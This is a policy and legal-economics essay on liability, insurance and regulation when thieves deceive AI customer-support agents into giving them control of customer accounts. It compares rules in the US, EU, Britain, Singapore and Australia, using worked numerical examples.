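| | No liability | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm buys | Nothing | The lock, and the daily review only if it expects a court to require one | The lock and the daily review |
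| Firm's spending on safeguards | $0 | $1.0m | $1.4m |
| Firm's refunds | $0 | $0 | $0.8m |
| Money that customers lose | $9.6m | $1.6m | $0 |
| What a court must find out | Nothing | Which safeguards were reasonable, and whether they would have stopped the theft | Whether the thief got in through support, and what he took |
| Customers' reason to take care | Strong, but they cannot repair the firm's check | Strong, since they bear the remaining thefts | Weak, unless refunds depend on it |

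American courts often judge negligence by a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. The lock would cost $1 million and prevent an expected $8 million in theft, so a firm without it would owe compensation for the thefts it would have stopped. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing blame for AI systems, would count a failure to test whether people can trick the system as strong evidence of carelessness. It would treat easily evaded safeguards the same way if sturdier ones were feasible.

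A firm could not easily escape liability by arguing that nobody foresaw how its agent would go wrong. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens, and that published incidents have put firms on notice.

Negligence works less well when outsiders can't see how much care the firm took. The potter's lawyer can find out whether the platform had a software lock, but will have much more trouble learning whether its staff read the logs attentively. The firm may therefore save the $0.4 million and hope that nobody notices. The potter would also have to pay experts to examine the platform's security to recover an $8,000 loss. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that fault-based rules work best where a court can reconstruct the exchange between the person and the AI, and that strict liability compensates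 victims better where that evidence is missing. Support chats leave a log, but the firm holds it, so a negligence rule needs a penalty for firms that lose their logs.

Under negligence, a careful firm also doesn't have to consider whether it should automate at all. Suppose no safeguard could bring the agent's takeovers below 900 a year, which is 700 more than with support workers. The firm would gain $4 million after paying for the lock, and customers would lose another $5.6 million. The firm would automate anyway under negligence, unless a court ruled that automating was itself careless, but it would keep its support workers under strict liability. Shavell drew this contrast in 1980.

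Strict liability also leads the firm to look for safeguards that courts don't know about, because each theft it prevents saves it $8,000. The usual objection is that customers will pay for this through higher prices. In the example, the firm's bill is $2.2 million a year, or $1.10 for each of its 2 million customers, who would otherwise lose an average of $4.80. Customers with nothing worth stealing would still pay the $1.10 and gain little.

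A better objection is that full liability for fraud would slow account recovery. It would lead the firm to buy the third check from the earlier example, which prevents $0.4 million of theft but locks out many honest customers. If the firm also owed each of those customers $1 for every day of a needless lockout, the check would cost it $0.66 million, more than the theft it prevents, and the firm would not use it. A firm that pays for thefts should therefore pay something for lockouts too.

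### Support workers, products and insurance as alternatives

Under vicarious liability, courts already make employers pay when a worker carelessly harms someone on the job, however well the employer chose and trained the worker. Gabison and Xian consider this a natural fit for AI agents as they become more autonomous. They also say that a principal (the person or company the agent works for) can be liable for its own carelessness in selecting or supervising an agent. Vicarious liability is narrower than strict liability, because a court would presumably have to decide whether a careful support worker would have let the caller in. If the thief gave every right answer, a careful worker would have done so, and the customer would bear the loss.

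*How to Count AIs* (2026), citing the legal scholar Alan Sykes, says the reason for vicarious liability is that a principal who pays for an agent's wrongs takes precautions against them. But it argues that AI agents will cause harm even when people train and deploy them with care, so the law needs ways to hold the agents themselves accountable. A support agent has no money of its own, so holding it accountable would change little when an account is stolen, and the firm would still have to pay.

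Whatever rule lawmakers choose should apply equally to support workers and software. Suppose the wage saving were only $2 million and strict liability applied only to AI. The firm would owe nothing for thefts that got past its workers but would pay $2.2 million for safeguards and refunds if it automated, so it wouldn't automate. Society would miss out on a $1.4 million gain, because automation with both safeguards would also halve the thefts. A rule that covered only workers would lead firms to automate to escape it.

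Blycha and colleagues call strict liability for companies that deploy AI agents an open legal question. The EU is extending strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, but its directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not purely financial loss, so the potter could not use it to recover the earnings.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that strict liability is possible for AI but argues that private insurance, like car or health insurance, handles unexpected losses more efficiently. Such a policy would repay the potter, but it would give the platform no reason to check identities unless her insurer could recover the money from the platform. That would still require a rule about when the platform is liable. She would also have to know that she needed the policy.

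### The thief's share of the blame

Under negligence, American juries often divide fault by percentage, and they could easily assign most of it to the thief. Suppose a jury gives the potter 10% of the fault for an $8,000 theft, the platform 20% and the thief 70%. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the platform owes $1,600, or 20% of the loss, and the potter bears the other $6,400 because the thief has vanished. In states with joint and several liability, where a victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant, the platform owes $7,200, or 90% of the loss. If the jury had given the platform only 10% of the fault, its share of the loss in the first group of states would have been below the 12.5% at which the invented firm buys its lock. Some states already make a party that carelessly exposed someone to a crime pay the criminal's share as well as its own.

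Jurors may also blame the software, which can't pay. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, such as a fake kidnapping call with a cloned voice and an AI that deleted business data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

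In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on part of its share. Some increase is expected, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. But in about a quarter of the judgements, the victim's or the user's share rose by more than this would explain. One participant first gave the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%.

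None of the experiment's cases involved an impostor deceiving a support agent, and real jurors discuss a case before deciding. The results still give some reason to expect that a firm could pay less by presenting its agent as independent. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. A law requiring the firm to refund the customer would avoid the problem, because no jury would have to divide the fault.

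### Setting the terms of a refund

The log would let lawmakers limit strict liability to thefts that begin in support. They could require courts to presume that support caused a theft if support had changed the account's contact details, password or second factor in the 30 days before it. The firm could defeat the presumption by showing that the owner made the change or that the thief got in another way. A firm without a log would have to pay.

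This limit would also preserve most of the customer's reason to take care, because she would still bear the losses from thefts that begin with a password she typed into a fake website. If the firm had to refund those thefts too, an excess would do little to make her more careful. The potter considers using a second factor a $5 nuisance each year, and with a $100 excess it would save her only 18 cents in expected losses. Reducing refunds by more than about 35% for customers without a second factor would make using one worth the nuisance to her. An excess is useful mainly for keeping out claims too small to be worth processing.

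Reducing the customer's compensation is harder to justify when the theft went through support and a second factor would have stopped it, as on Instagram. A reduction might be fair if the firm had clearly prompted the customer to turn on the second factor and its support agent could not remove it just because someone asked. A 40% reduction would still leave the firm with 60% of the loss.

A cap on refunds lowers the firm's share most for the accounts that thieves want most. With a cap of $5,000, the firm pays 62.5% of an $8,000 loss but only 5% of a $100,000 loss, which is too small a share to lead the invented firm to buy its lock for such accounts. Lawmakers could apply strict liability up to the cap and negligence above it. International law treats airlines similarly when passengers are injured, letting the airline avoid paying above a fixed amount if it proves that it was not negligent.

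Liability could also lead firms to refuse risky customers. If a seller's account costs a platform more in expected refunds than it brings in, the platform would rather close it. Most of these sellers would be better off if the platform could charge them for the extra risk instead, though a poor seller might be unable to pay.

The other worry is that customers will make false claims. A customer could have a friend pose as the thief and take the money, then ask the firm for a refund. The firm can trace where the money went and which device made the request, and the British and American evidence suggests that such fraud would be limited. But that evidence comes from banks, which know their customers' real identities. A platform that lets people register under invented names would have more trouble exposing this fraud and would need time to investigate large claims.

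### Accounts that hold no money

A refund rule covers only the money the thief took. Courts could ask each victim to prove other losses, but few could do so at reasonable cost. A fixed payment per stolen account is cheaper and can still give the firm the right incentive, because the firm responds to its total bill. Suppose thieves steal 1,000 accounts, 900 from ordinary users and 100 from sellers. If each ordinary user suffers $100 of harm and each seller $5,000, the total harm is $590,000, and a fixed payment of $590 per account would cost the firm exactly that. But the sellers would get far too little, and an ordinary user could profit by reporting a theft that never happened.

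A payment for each day the owner is locked out fits the harm better. It gives the firm a reason to restore the account quickly, and a false claimant would gain little if the firm returned the account the next morning. If the lockouts averaged ten days, Meta would have owed its 20,225 victims about $4 million at $20 a day. Owners with larger losses could still try to prove them, and sellers could estimate theirs from past sales.

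A firm can usually restore the account, and getting it back is worth more than money to someone whose username is valuable to collectors. Any sum awarded for exposed private messages is somewhat arbitrary, but awarding nothing would treat the exposure as harmless.

### People who never dealt with support

Suppose 200 of the potter's followers each pay $60 for dinner sets that don't exist. They lose $12,000 and she loses $8,000. A platform that must refund only the potter pays 40% of the combined $20,000 loss, and in the earlier model it would allow fraud at two and a half times the best rate.

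The platform's contracts do not help the followers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that contracts divide losses between the companies that supply and deploy AI but leave out the person harmed, and that a party with no exposure to the losses will invest too little in prevention. A follower could sue, but few people would sue over $60, and courts are wary of making a firm liable to an unlimited number of strangers.

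A narrower duty would cover payments people made between the takeover and the platform's public warning in response to the thief's posts. The platform would then save money by warning followers quickly. It would not have to pay people who merely lost trust in the potter.

Where banks must already refund the followers, the law could let them recover the money from the platform. Banks have the payment records and enough claims to justify a lawsuit. The EU's pending Payment Services Regulation, as legislators agreed it in November 2025, would let payment firms that have refunded victims recover from a platform, but only if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and left it up. In the potter's case, nobody may report the false sale until the money has gone, and the platform would then owe nothing under this rule, even though its own agent let the thief in.

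### Passing the loss to the vendor and the model developer

A firm that has reimbursed its customers will want to recover the money from whoever supplied the faulty agent, but current contracts let it recover little. Sierra, which sells AI support agents to businesses, caps each side's liability in its standard *Platform Services Agreement* (2026) at the fees the client paid in the previous twelve months. The cap doubles if a breach of the data protection terms leads to a security incident. The agreement excludes liability for indirect losses and lost revenue.

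The vendor Sierra promises to defend clients against outsiders' claims (an indemnity) only if the claims concern intellectual property. The client must defend Sierra if someone claims that an agent the client built invades privacy or leads to a breach of the law, and the limit on liability does not apply to that obligation. The client may therefore owe Sierra more than Sierra could owe the client. Large clients can negotiate different terms in their order forms, but a small shop probably has to accept these.

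Suppose the invented firm pays a vendor $1 million a year on terms like these, and a fault in the vendor's software causes $8 million of thefts. The firm can recover at most $1 million, or $2 million if the higher limit applies. It may recover nothing if a court treats refunds to customers as an indirect loss.

The vendor has the same difficulty recovering losses from the language model's developer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also limit liability to the previous twelve months' fees and indemnify customers only for intellectual property claims. Suppose the vendor has 100 clients like the invented firm and pays a model developer $0.2 million a year for each. If a fault in the model caused $8 million of thefts at each client, the losses would total $800 million and the vendor could recover at most $20 million, or 2.5%.

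These contracts also make the buyer responsible for checking what the AI produces. Anthropic requires its business customers to decide where human review is appropriate. Cognition, which sells an AI agent that writes software, disclaims all liability in its *Master Services Agreement* for the consequences of a customer's failure to review the output. A programmer can read code before using it, but automated support saves the firm money because nobody reads each answer before the agent acts. A clause like this would therefore make the firm liable for nearly every mistake.

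In its filing for the quarter to 31 July 2026, reproduced by opencapital.sh, Salesforce, which now owns Fin, warns investors in general terms that its security could fail through attempts to trick employees, customers or vendors into disclosing information, or through the use of AI in its own products. It had identified no security incident with a material financial impact on itself. Others could still have suffered large losses, because a theft from a client's customer would cost Salesforce little under contracts of this kind. According to the filing, many of its agreements require it to indemnify clients for intellectual property claims.

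A vendor that can prevent $8 million of thefts for $1 million should be willing to accept the risk of those thefts for a higher fee. One reason vendors don't offer this may be that firms rarely ask for it, since they pay so little of the loss. Making the deploying firm strictly liable would give it a reason to ask, and contracts might then change without further changes in the law. That seems more plausible for large firms than for small ones, which have little bargaining power and cannot judge a vendor's security.

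Lawmakers could instead set the vendor's share. The British refund rule splits each refund equally between two payment firms, which saves them from arguing over fault. An equal split would suit support fraud less well, because sometimes the vendor wrote the faulty check and sometimes the firm using the agent did. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility by control in a related case, where customers send their own AI agents to act on a platform. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions beyond the agent's permissions and for missing logs, the platform for careless identity checks, and the account holder for deliberate misuse. Under the same approach to support, the firm would usually be responsible for deciding what counts as proof of identity, and the vendor for an agent that ignored that decision. The customer should not have to wait while they settle this,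 so she could claim from the firm, which she knows, and the firm could claim from the vendor.

### What insurance can cover

Insurers have so far covered much of this risk unintentionally. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sat in existing policies, such as cyber and professional liability cover, whose prices did not account for it. Trout works for an AI insurer and several co-authors work in insurance, so they have an interest in firms buying more cover.

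*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that insurers began excluding generative AI from general liability policies in January 2026, while some started selling dedicated AI cover with limits in the tens of millions of dollars. A firm that relies on its general liability policy may discover only after a theft that its AI agent is not covered.

Xu and colleagues propose a way to price the risk. The insurer would look at each task an agent performs, using the record of its actions and the value of what it could damage. The premium is

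(1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

where θ covers costs and profit and λ is the price of holding money ready for bad outcomes. Applied to a whole year, the formula shows why automation can cost more to insure even when average losses stay the same. The earlier example compared support workers whose scattered errors cost about $100,000 every year with an AI agent that had a 2% chance each year of a flaw costing $5 million. With θ at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, the workers' errors would cost about $131,000 to insure. For the agent, the average loss in the worst 5% of years is $2 million, so the premium would be $320,000.

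In a simulation, Xu and colleagues found that charging all customers the same price for the same AI product made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. Financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Insurers have no claims history for AI agents, so the researchers set the losses by their own rules, and the size of these gaps depends on those rules. The controls they tested, such as sending a risky action to a person, cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. That test used records from coding agents, and support agents that have been deceived may behave differently.

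Insurers normally cope with uncertainty by covering many firms, but this fails if one fault hits all of them. Trout and colleagues report that three model developers account for more than 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms, each with a 2% chance of losing $5 million to a flaw. If all the firms share the same flaw, the insurer faces a 2% chance of a $500 million loss.

| | Each firm has its own flaws | One vendor's flaw affects all 100 firms |
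|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10m | $10m |
| Claims in a typical year | about $10m | $0 |
| Claims in a very bad year | above $35m about once in 1,000 years | $500m once in 50 years |

Covering more firms does not reduce an insurer's risk from a flaw they share. If q is the chance of a shared failure, Xu and colleagues show that the variance of the average loss per firm never falls below q(1 − q) times the square of the difference between a firm's expected loss in a shared failure and in an ordinary year. In this example, the standard deviation of the average loss stays at $700,000 per firm however many firms the insurer covers. If the flaws were separate, it would be $70,000 for 100 firms and would keep falling as more joined.

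Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at the model developer. That is reasonable for an insurer, but the firm's contracts also limit what it can recover from the vendor, and the vendor's contract limits what the vendor can recover from the developer. The largest losses would therefore fall on the firm's capital and, when that ran out, on its customers. Insurance with a payout limit, reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy) and a public fund could each cover part of these losses.

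Even good insurance can weaken the firm's incentive to prevent fraud. Suppose the hypothetical firm is strictly liable and buys a policy that pays 90% of its losses at a price that doesn't depend on its safeguards. It bears only 10% of each theft, so it skips the lock, just as it did when customers bore the losses. If the insurer inspects the system and charges $7.2 million more when there is no lock, the firm buys the lock. The insurer could also refuse to cover a firm that doesn't have one.

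Bauer's model leads to a similar conclusion for professional firms that must keep skilled people to catch an AI's mistakes. Insurance weakens their incentive to keep those skills, partly because the insurer charges careful and careless firms the same, and audits remove that part of the problem. The model is theoretical and concerns skilled professionals, but audits should play the same role for support desks.

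Trout and colleagues want insurers to price policies using regular tests in which experts try to break the agent, along with monitoring between renewals. They point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to set safety standards for electrical equipment. But they concede that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse of AI. Criminals who commit support fraud adapt to each new safeguard, so an insurer's tests will go out of date faster than tests of wiring did.

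Small firms may be unable to pay even when they are liable. A firm with $0.5 million in assets that owes $8 million can pay at most about 6% of it, which is too little to make the lock worth buying. *Delegation Rights* suggests requiring providers of high-risk agents to carry insurance or post a bond (money set aside in advance to pay claims). Requiring the same of firms that deploy agents would protect customers and bring in an insurer with a reason to inspect. But a small shop that saves $5 on each of 10,000 contacts a year gains $50,000, which the premium could easily use up. Such a shop could still let an AI agent answer questions and have a person make any changes to accounts.

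## Rules on identity checks, human contact and disclosure

The threat of a lawsuit gives a small shop little reason to keep an AI support agent away from customers' accounts if the shop could never repay a mass theft. A regulator could order the shop to restrict the agent before anyone loses money. In his 1984 paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell argued that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

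### Shavell's tests and AI support

Firms usually know their own risks better than a regulator does, which favours liability over uniform rules. Suppose a regulator makes every firm wait a day before changing a customer's email address. Two firms each handle 100,000 such changes a year, 100 of them fraudulent, and the delay stops half the fraud. If the delay costs each honest customer $1, it costs each firm's customers about $100,000 a year. It prevents $400,000 of theft at a marketplace where each stolen account loses $8,000, but only $5,000 at a discussion forum where each loses $100. Firms that had to pay for both thefts and delays would choose correctly whether to impose the wait, while the regulator would need figures from each of them.

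That advantage disappears when the firm doesn't know its risk either. Meta apparently took 44 days to notice the Instagram thefts. A regulator that received reports from many firms might recognise a new method of deceiving AI agents before any one firm did.

Some firms can't pay for all the harm they cause, which favours regulation over liability, especially for small firms. In an earlier example, an AI agent had a 2% chance each year of a flaw that would cost customers $5 million, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A firm with $500,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 a year. It wouldn't spend $30,000 a year on a test that always caught the flaw, even though the test would save an expected $70,000 a year after its cost.

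Victims are unlikely to sue, which is another reason to favour regulation. The potter can't tell whether support or malware let the thief in, and each of her followers lost only $60. A regulator can act without waiting for a lawsuit, as the European Commission did in December 2026 when it accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

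Liability costs less to administer than regulation because courts act only after a theft, while inspectors must visit careful and careless firms alike. At $20,000 per inspection, checking the 30,000 businesses that use Fin would cost $600 million. Inspecting the vendors would be much cheaper, but it would miss each firm's own decisions about what counts as proof of identity. Regulators can keep costs down by choosing rules whose compliance they can check in a firm's logs, such as a requirement to notify the old address whenever someone changes it.

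Shavell concluded that regulation and liability often work best together. In a companion paper, he showed that a regulator who can also rely on liability should set a lower standard than one who can't, because liability gives riskier firms a reason to exceed it. He also argued that firms meeting the standard should remain liable, since otherwise they would have no reason to take precautions the regulator hadn't thought of.

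### American rules on SIM swaps

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, adopted rules against SIM swap fraud in November 2023. Before moving a number to a new SIM card, a carrier must confirm the customer's identity using a secure method that does not rely on easily found personal details, recent payments or call records. It must warn the customer before making the change and offer a free account lock. It must also prevent employees from seeing a caller's records until the caller has passed the check.

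These rules address both failures that Lee and colleagues found in 2019, weak questions and workers who skipped the check. But the rules require no waiting period, so a customer who is asleep when the warning arrives may still lose the number.

Carriers had until 8 July 2024 to comply with the rules. A few days before the deadline, FCC staff suspended it until the White House budget office had reviewed the rules' record-keeping requirements. The suspension had no end date, so whether carriers must comply now depends on whether that review has finished. A liability rule would also have taken time to pass, but courts could have applied it without a paperwork review.

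The rules would do more to prevent fraud than to help people who had already lost money. Carriers must investigate a fraudulent swap and restore the customer's service for free, but the rules don't require them to repay what the thief took from the customer's other accounts. A customer might use a breach of the rules to support a claim like Michael Terpin's against AT&T.

The duty to hide records also leaves out AI support agents, because it applies to "employees" who take customers' calls. The general duty to confirm identity would still apply, but a rule about which accounts a support channel can open, whether people or AI run it, would be harder to avoid.

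### The EU Payment Services Regulation

The EU is close to adopting a law that imposes duties and liability for breaching them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on the Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved the package on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). A rejection seems unlikely, since the same committee backed the deal in May by 50 votes to 2 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, which would be late 2028 if the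 EU publishes it in January 2027.

The compromise text of April 2026 appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its main new refund right covers bank impersonation. If a fraudster poses as the customer's own bank, through a channel that seems to belong to the bank, and persuades her to send money, the bank must refund the full amount. The channel can be a phone number, an email address or a copy of the bank's website, so a false AI support chat on a copied site should count. The customer must tell the bank without undue delay and report the fraud to the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it must prove any fraud or gross negligence it alleges.

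The British reimbursement requirement covers many more scams than the EU refund right but caps the refund at £85,000. The EU right has no cap, but it doesn't cover a customer who pays someone posing as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser. According to the Council of the European Union text, legislators kept it narrow because of the cost to payment firms and the danger that customers would become less vigilant. Britain's first year of wider refunds offers little evidence that refunds make customers less vigilant.

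**Monitoring.** For other scams, the customer's refund depends on what the banks did. The sending bank must screen each payment for signs of fraud before making it, and the receiving bank must screen it before releasing the money. If the sending bank can't show the customer that both banks did this, it must refund her, even if she was grossly negligent. If the sending bank has objective reasons to suspect fraud, it must hold the payment. If it fails to hold it, the customer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. In both cases the bank has to prove that it complied.

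This is a negligence rule with the burden of proof reversed, and it may shift less money than it seems to. Banks screen payments with software that keeps records, so most will be able to prove that they screened a given payment. The duty to hold suspicious payments also gives banks a reason to use less sensitive software, because sensitive software flags more payments, and each flag exposes the bank to liability. The regulation lists some signs that the software must take into account, such as known fraud methods, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

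Customers bore about three quarters of the fraud losses that payment firms resident in Ireland recorded in 2025 (€84 million of €112.7 million), according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). They bore this share even though EU rules already make banks refund most unauthorised payments.

Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, banks can recover refunds from platforms that leave reported fraud online, but only if the refund was for an unauthorised payment or a payment the customer was tricked into making by someone impersonating a bank.

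The potter's case shows how little this covers. Her followers chose to pay for dinner sets, and nobody posed as their bank, so their banks would normally owe them nothing and have nothing to recover. If the thief had instead used her account to send followers to a copy of their bank's website and emptied their bank accounts, their banks would have to refund them. The banks could then recover the money from the platform if someone had reported the posts and the platform had left them up.

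**Changes to an account.** The most important provision for AI support requires a bank to apply strong customer authentication when a customer changes her password or contact details online. The bank must check two independent proofs of different kinds, such as a password and a registered phone. Current EU law already requires this for remote actions that carry a risk of fraud, but the new text explicitly covers these changes. A bank whose AI agent replaced a phone number after hearing only a name and postal address would break the rule, and the customer would bear none of the resulting payment losses unless she had acted fraudulently.

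The regulation requires the verification step and makes a bank that skips it bear the full loss. The rule also makes recovery harder for an honest customer who has lost her phone. Banks must therefore offer more than one way to authenticate and help customers who struggle, and they may not require a smartphone unless the customer has agreed to an app-only service.

A four-hour delay applies by default when a customer remotely raises a spending limit or activates the bank's app on a new device. The bank must notify the customer of either change immediately, and must use more than one channel when the app is activated on a new device. The delay gives less protection at night, because a thief who activates the app at 1 a.m. can use it at 5 a.m., before most victims have seen the message. Customers may shorten the delay or switch it off, but that change takes effect only after the existing delay.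 The text sets no such delay for a change of email address.

The regulation weakens customers' position in one respect. Since the Court of Justice ruling in October, a bank must refund an unauthorised payment first and argue about gross negligence later. The new text lets a bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence investigate for up to 15 business days and then refuse a refund. The customer would again have to complain or sue, although the bank must first ask for her account of events and can't treat her silence as proof. The change should matter little when a fraudster deceived the bank's own agent, because the customer did nothing careless.

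Enforcement remains a problem even where the law is clear. A Belgian advisory commission found that some banks impose unlawful conditions on phishing refunds, according to The Brussels Times' *Banks called out for strict phishing refund laws* (2026).

### A right to reach a person

The regulation is narrower than Parliament's announcement, which promised customers human support, "not only chatbots". A bank must always offer a free way to report a lost, stolen or misused payment card or login, or to ask the bank to unblock one. It must also provide a person for these purposes, at least during business hours. An AI support agent could take the reports at other times. Once the bank has a report, it must stop all further use of the card or login.

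Two senators introduced a broader American proposal, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, in July 2025. According to the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* from Senator Gallego's office, firms would have to disclose at the start of a conversation that the customer is dealing with an AI, and immediately transfer customers who ask to a person in the United States. Firms would certify their compliance every year to the Federal Trade Commission, which could treat breaches as unfair or deceptive business practices. The bill would also penalise firms that move call centre work abroad. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

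*The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports objections from industry analysts who doubt that regulators could enforce the bill. One traced a call that seemed local to Los Angeles and found it had come from the Philippines through Kansas. This is a good objection to the rule on location but a weak one to the right to a person, since a customer can easily tell whether a firm transferred her. Another objection is that the bill would lengthen queues and raise prices. If customers asked for a person in 30% of the invented firm's 1 million yearly contacts, at $6 each, the extra $1.8 million would use up more than a third of the $5 million that the firm saves by automating. If only people reporting a theft or a locked account had the right, and they made up 2% of contacts, the cost would be $120,000.

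This narrower right gives victims most of the benefit. An AI agent would keep rejecting the potter because the thief has replaced her contact details. A person could look at the account's history, see that the address changed an hour before she complained, and freeze the account. That person needs the authority to freeze accounts, which the bill doesn't require firms to give. The firm can safely demand less proof for a freeze than for a change, because a mistaken freeze delays the owner by some hours, whereas an impostor who gets the account can take everything in it.

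The right to reach a person does not make identity checks more secure, and it can increase fraud because fraudsters can ask for a person too. In the earlier comparison of scattered errors with a shared flaw, if every fraudster asked for a person, the 200 thefts a year that support workers let through would return. A firm can avoid this by putting the same software lock in front of its workers and its AI.

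Competition may also lead companies to offer human contact without a law requiring it. An analyst in Mitchell's article recalls that some banks began without live agents and added them when customers demanded it. The case for relying on competition is stronger here than for security, because customers notice when nobody answers but can't see a weak identity check. It is weakest for platforms like Instagram, where the people who need help most are locked out of accounts they can't easily replace.

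### Breach notices and AI labels

American state laws require breach notices, which mainly help victims protect their other accounts. In the best-known study of the laws' effect on crime, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared states before and after the laws passed and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6%.

Breach notices come too late to save stolen accounts. Meta formally notified Instagram users nine weeks after the thefts began. The duty to notify generally starts when a firm discovers a breach, so a firm that doesn't monitor its AI agent has nothing to report. On its own, the duty could therefore discourage monitoring. But disclosure also gives insurers and regulators the figures they need to judge how often AI support fails. Outsiders know the scale of the Instagram thefts only because Meta had to report them to the states.

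The Payment Services Regulation also requires payment firms to report how much fraud they refunded, how much they refused to refund and why. The European authorities will publish these figures only as totals, so customers won't be able to compare banks. Naming each bank would probably add little pressure from customers, since Britain's published rankings had little effect, but it would help researchers.

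An AI label does even less against support fraud. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. In support fraud, the thief reads the label, while the account's owner isn't part of the conversation and gets neither a warning nor a claim from it. The label may help a customer seeking advice, since she might double-check a machine's answer, and it tells her when to ask for a person.

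Disclosure can prevent fraud when a notice goes to the owner's old contact details before a change takes effect, because she can still object.

### Singapore and Australia

Singapore and Australia both tie a firm's liability to specific duties, but they divide the loss differently. Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied since 16 December 2024. Banks must block high-risk actions for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, which approves payments from her phone. They must also send real-time alerts, take reports at any hour, and give customers a switch that blocks their own accounts. Phone companies must filter scam texts. A bank that fails any of its duties bears the whole loss. If the bank meets its duties but the phone company doesn't, the phone company bears the loss.

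Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, sets broader duties to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. It is meant to apply first to banks, phone companies and certain digital platforms, but the duties bind a sector only once the government has designated it. Customers can seek compensation from any firm whose breach contributed to their loss, and several firms can share liability. Regulators can also seek penalties of more than A$50 million. The Treasury was still consulting on the designations and detailed codes in late 2025, with a staged start planned from 2026, so the framework has had little time to produce results.

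| Scheme | When firms pay | Who bears the loss if every firm complied |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, reimbursement requirement | For most domestic scams, whatever they did | Payment firms, half each |
| EU, payment monitoring | When they can't prove that they screened the payment, or didn't hold a suspicious one | Customer, except in bank impersonation |
| Singapore | When they broke a listed duty, with the bank first in line | Customer |
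| Australia | When a breach of duty contributed to the loss | Customer |

Singapore's approach is cheap to run because a dispute depends on whether the bank sent an alert or waited 12 hours, which its records can show. It gives banks a strong reason to meet every listed duty but almost none to do more, as Shavell warned. Thieves can also plan around fixed thresholds. One duty requires banks to act when more than half the money in an account holding at least S$50,000 leaves within a day, so a thief can avoid triggering it by taking slightly less than half. Australia's duty to take reasonable steps can expand as methods of fraud change, but customers will have to argue over what was reasonable, often against several firms at once.

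Neither scheme fits support fraud well. Singapore's scheme covers customers who entered their details on a fake website or app, which the potter never did. Australia's scheme covers attempts to deceive consumers, but here the thief deceived the firm's AI agent. Her followers have a better chance in Australia because the thief deceived them through the platform. If the government designates the platform, and the platform failed to take reasonable steps against the false sale, it could owe them compensation even though they have no contract with the potter's support desk.
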